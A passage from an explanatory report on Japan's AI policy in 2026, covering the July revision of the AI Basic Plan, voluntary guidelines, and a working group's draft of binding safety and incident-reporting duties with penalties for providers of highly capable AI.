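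### The revision of the plan in July 2026

The first plan was to be updated every year for the time being, but the government revised it after less than seven months. It released a draft on 19 June 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), and a version for the expert panel by early July. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) confirms that the Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July.

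Jiji connected the revision with the arrival of powerful models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the cyberattacks they might enable. The plan refers more generally to "highly capable frontier AI" and describes the rapid spread of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, carry out and correct their own work towards a goal. Economic worries also contributed, since by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment.

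In July, the Cabinet revised the AI Basic Plan but not the Article 13 guideline. English news reports can mislead readers about this. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) called the plan "AI policy guidelines" and said the originals dated from December, the same month as the Article 13 guideline.

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
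|---|---|---|
| New risks | AI agents appear mainly as an opportunity | Chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility and autonomous cyberattacks |
| Criminal misuse | Cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes | Adds terrorism, including chemical, biological and nuclear attacks |
| Article 16 | Research on deepfakes and similar problems | "More agile" research and studies |
| Review of the law | Existing regulations in general | Continuous review that expressly includes the AI Promotion Act |
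| Article 13 guideline | To be prepared and publicised | Cited by title and date as already in place |
| AISI | Larger staff and broader evaluations | Adds evaluation of frontier models for threats to national security |
| Help for citizens | Advice on intellectual property infringement | Adds wider public advice services for people harmed by AI |

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) covers some dangers that the guideline does not specifically address, particularly terrorism with weapons of mass destruction and attacks by autonomous systems. But it addresses them through government work: the police are to improve their response, AISI is to evaluate advanced models, and ministries are to use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in important systems.

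The second plan keeps the voluntary approach. It promises further guidelines, including legal analysis of how AI use can infringe people's rights, and again calls for thorough dissemination. It does not announce or set a date for a new version of the Article 13 guideline, but two of its measures could lead to a revision. The Headquarters is to gather information on technology and incidents and use it to encourage ministries to review their AI rules and guidelines. AISI's evaluation results are also supposed to inform guidelines.

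The June draft already contained the promise to review the Act, and the expert panel version kept it word for word. Other passages changed in the final plan. Both drafts named deepfakes among the harms of the previous six months, but the English text of the final plan lists infringements of portrait rights and copyright, and the unauthorised use of voice recordings. The drafts proposed to keep examining young people's social environment, while the final text commits the government to taking "necessary measures as appropriate".

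On 7 July the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). The council's main purpose was to help a shrinking population use AI more widely, in fields such as medical care and transport. The second plan therefore supported reforms to remove obstacles to AI use as well as reforms to respond to more serious risks.

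Both drafts also proposed reconsidering the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The guideline's ten elements build on those principles, so changing the principles would give the Headquarters a reason to revise the elements too.

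## Use in 2026 and the proposal for binding duties

In 2026 the government publicised the guideline and kept working on more detailed voluntary guidance. By the autumn it had concluded that voluntary guidance was not enough for the most capable AI, and a working group began to design binding duties.

### Dissemination and related guidance

The health ministry's letter to hospitals in March 2026 went to a sector that used little AI. The online newspaper 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) puts the rate of generative AI adoption and use in medical care, nursing care and welfare at 8.9%.

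Companies that want practical instructions still have to use the AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.2 came out in March 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reports that a study group at the communications ministry started work on the next version on 30 October and that the update is due in March 2027. It is to cover AI agents and "physical AI" such as robots, and include measures such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and stopping it when it behaves abnormally. The study group's draft sets out these measures separately for developers, providers and users. The Article 13 guideline has nothing so specific on agents, and its Part 2 addresses all businesses together.

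A separate group of experts has been revising the business guidelines' material on AI risks since August. In three meetings it moved from a draft list of risks to a draft classification and then to draft basic principles, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The secretariat's papers for all three meetings are not public, so companies cannot yet see how the categories will compare with the risks named in the guideline.

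An August 2026 code asks generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data. The guideline already asks providers to tell users their policy on collecting it. Both are voluntary, so a rights holder cannot use either to compel an answer.

In its November 2025 summary of the guideline's outline, the Cabinet Office also proposed that AISI evaluate AI models on the basis of the guideline, the AI Guidelines for Business and similar documents. These evaluations could define elements like safety and fairness in measurable terms, at least for the models AISI examined.

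No one appears to have published a count of the organisations that follow the guideline, or a study of whether it has changed what they do. Reports under the Hiroshima framework are a poor substitute because they come from a few developers that chose to disclose their work, and some of that work predates the guideline.

### The case for and against voluntary guidance

The government never presented voluntary guidance as complete or permanent. In the summary of their February 2025 interim report, the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation recommended a suitable combination of laws and guidelines to both promote innovation and address risk. The state would prepare guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process, businesses would cooperate, and existing sector laws would cover AI in essential services. They also called for further study of the legal framework once these measures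 were in place.

The main argument for this approach is that AI raises very different problems in different fields, such as medicine, banking and video games. Hospitals and banks already answer to regulators who know their work, and a single AI law could duplicate those regulators' rules. Members of the 2026 working group also warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a new law applied to them. That concern carries more weight in Japan than it would in a country where AI use is already widespread, because Japan's adoption of AI has been slow, which was one of the reasons for passing the Act.

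The argument against voluntary guidance is that it depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, and the state most needs information from the unwilling ones. A careless developer can avoid writing reports and paying for outside tests, even if its more careful competitors do both. The government found some evidence of this problem in its own inquiries. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group's draft outline of 18 November records that some businesses did not cooperate with investigations under Article 16, which allows the state to study cases of harm and give advice. The outline does not name the businesses or describe the inquiries.

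This finding concerns requests for information, so it is weak evidence of whether companies follow the guideline on matters such as bias or continuity planning. It is stronger evidence that the duty to cooperate under Article 7 has little practical force.

### The working group's first two meetings

Supplementary Article 2 requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and social and economic change. The Cabinet Office's working group on the institutional framework (制度の在り方検討ワーキンググループ) is carrying out this review. It first met on 28 October 2026, ten months after the Headquarters adopted the guideline, and reports to the expert panel that worked on the guideline. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) lists seven members under Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Two of them, Naoto Ikegai and Miho Naganuma, had questioned in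 December 2025 how the guideline would work in practice.

The founding papers attribute the review to growing concern that highly capable AI will put lives in serious danger, through misuse or unexpected behavior. At the first meeting, members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas and failed in others. One suggested that the time might have come to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that Article 16 deals with infringements of rights that have already happened, and asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely. Sector laws did not fill this gap because they mostly govern the use of AI rather than the development and testing of models.

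Members also raised problems that a new law might not solve. If Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, domestic companies would bear most of the burden. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no identifiable developer to regulate. Some members wanted the group to consider emergency orders and immediate criminal penalties where public safety was at stake.

On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related systems. Two days later the working group discussed a first draft from its secretariat. The draft divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into specified risks and all others. Only one of the four combinations had a strong need for binding law:

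| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above the capability threshold** | New binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The secretariat also distinguished providers of AI services from their users. It gave priority to duties for providers because existing laws did not cover providers adequately. For users, criminal law and sector laws could already deal with much of the problem, and soft law could help with the rest.

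### What the companies wanted

The working group heard six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI Japan's papers. OpenAI is one of the companies that the new duties would most obviously affect, so the lack of its paper leaves a gap in the public record. 日本時事新聞 describes the positions of three of the others.

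Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. Its proposed binding duties included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It wanted countries to recognise one another's procedures, so that one evaluation and one report would be enough for all of them. It also asked Japan to count a report under the Hiroshima framework towards any statutory reporting duty. The guideline already suggests using that framework voluntarily.

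Google was more cautious, advising against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every business, regardless of its size, its home country, or whether its models were open-weight.

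SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, asked the state to limit reports to what it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. It was also concerned about competition from abroad, because a law that did not cover services run by foreign companies or from foreign servers would put the cost of safety on the companies easiest to regulate.

All three companies were open to some reporting to the state. They differed mainly on when duties should begin and how broad they should be. Anthropic's regular risk reports would give officials information before an accident, whereas under Google's terms officials would receive an incident report only after serious damage.

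### From the draft outline to the planned bill

The working group held its third meeting by circulating papers on 18 November. According to the draft outline, AI development or use as such should not be regulated, Japan's basic policy of promoting AI and improving its international competitiveness need not change, and a general law on all AI risks would be inappropriate. New duties would apply only where existing law cannot cope with unknown risks, or where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a realistic danger. The outline names cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious social disruption.

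A provider would come under the law if its AI could play a central part in causing such harm and the service was used in Japan to a certain extent. The provider could be based anywhere. The working group would consider exempting services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose. A company that builds a regulated model into its own product would probably not have the same duties because, according to the outline, it is more reasonable for the provider of the underlying model to deal with these risks.

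The draft outline does not set the capability threshold. The working group's papers compare the European Union's presumption that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk from 10^25 computing operations with the 10^26 threshold used in California and other American states. A member argued that computing requirements would fall over time and that Japan would also need to measure capability directly. Such measurement would suit AISI's planned larger role, but companies would need to know the test in advance to judge whether the law covered them.

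Penalties are meant to be "indirect", so a provider would not be punished solely for neglecting its safety duty. The state would first request information or recommend measures, and penalties would follow if the provider refused. The outline is less clear about exactly when penalties would apply. In its explanation, they are for ignoring recommendations or requests for reports, but in its list of legal provisions, they are for breaching reporting duties or orders. Under the list's wording, a company could reject a recommendation without penalty until officials turned it into an order, but failing to report a serious incident could be an offence in itself.

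On 27 November the government presented the outline of a bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) says that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that companies developing and operating highly capable AI would have to report serious incidents.

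*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) contains much more detail, including fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. These figures are less certain than the general design because Jiji's report does not include them.

| Subject | Draft of 11 November | Draft outline of 18 November | Reports on the outline of 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Measures against specified risks | Measures against risks from AI | Measures to prevent cyberattacks; checks on users of AI with offensive cyber abilities (Faisal) |
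| Reporting | Reports to the state | Reports of serious harm, and reports at the state's request | Reports of serious incidents; penalties for false reports (Faisal) |
| State powers | Recommendations and orders | Recommendations and orders | On-site inspections and publication of companies' names (Faisal) |
| Scope | Capability threshold to be decided | Capability and use in Japan | Designation by performance and number of users (Faisal) |
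| AISI | Role under discussion | Larger role | Technical assessment of models and safeguards (Faisal) |

If the bill allows officials to publish names, it will revive an idea from the January 2025 plans. Publication could matter more to a large company than the fine, because the reported maximum fine is below the $1 million civil penalty that the working group's papers list for California and other states, and far below the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

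Enforcement against foreign companies remains the hardest practical problem. The law can cover a service because people in Japan use it, but inspecting a developer's offices or collecting a fine overseas is harder. According to Kyodo's report on the 11 November meeting, also relayed by IT之家, the question of how to protect Japanese users of American models was still unresolved. The major American developers have much more reason to comply than an anonymous group that releases an open-weight model, because they have customers and reputations to protect in Japan.

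The government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji. Faisal expects it to be submitted in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in mid-January. The review of the Act is also on the agenda of the AI and digital reform council, which the government decided in July to create. The council first met on 22 October and is due to produce an interim summary by the end of 2026. However, 日本時事新聞 reports that work on stronger AI governance will take concrete form only after the New Year.

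### What would change for the guideline

None of the five provisions in the draft outline concerns Article 13 or calls for a new version of the guideline. The state would still have to maintain guidelines, and this one would remain voluntary. It would still apply in the three areas that the working group leaves to existing laws and guidelines, which probably include most everyday uses of AI.

A highly capable model could come under both the new law and the guideline. For example, if a foreign developer's model could find weaknesses in computer networks and also produce sexual deepfakes, the new law would require the developer to guard against serious cyberattacks. Deepfakes of individuals would most likely fall outside the law's specified risks, so criminal law and the guideline would still govern them. The same would be true of biased output, requests about training data and payments to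 data holders.

The proposal would change little for the software firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model. The model's provider might have to report serious incidents and answer to AISI, but the firm and the employers that buy its tool would still work from the guideline, data protection law and employment law. Both might benefit indirectly if the provider tested its model more thoroughly.

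The amendment would fill the guideline's gaps on incident reporting and catastrophic risks, but only for the most capable AI. The planned provisions would not require a company to tell the government if its less capable chatbot harmed a user.

The guideline could also help define the new safety duty. The draft outline requires "measures" without specifying whether these include independent tests before release, which the guideline calls only "desirable". If the government makes such tests compulsory for some developers, the Headquarters may want to revise that passage so that companies know when the tests are a legal duty rather than a voluntary request.
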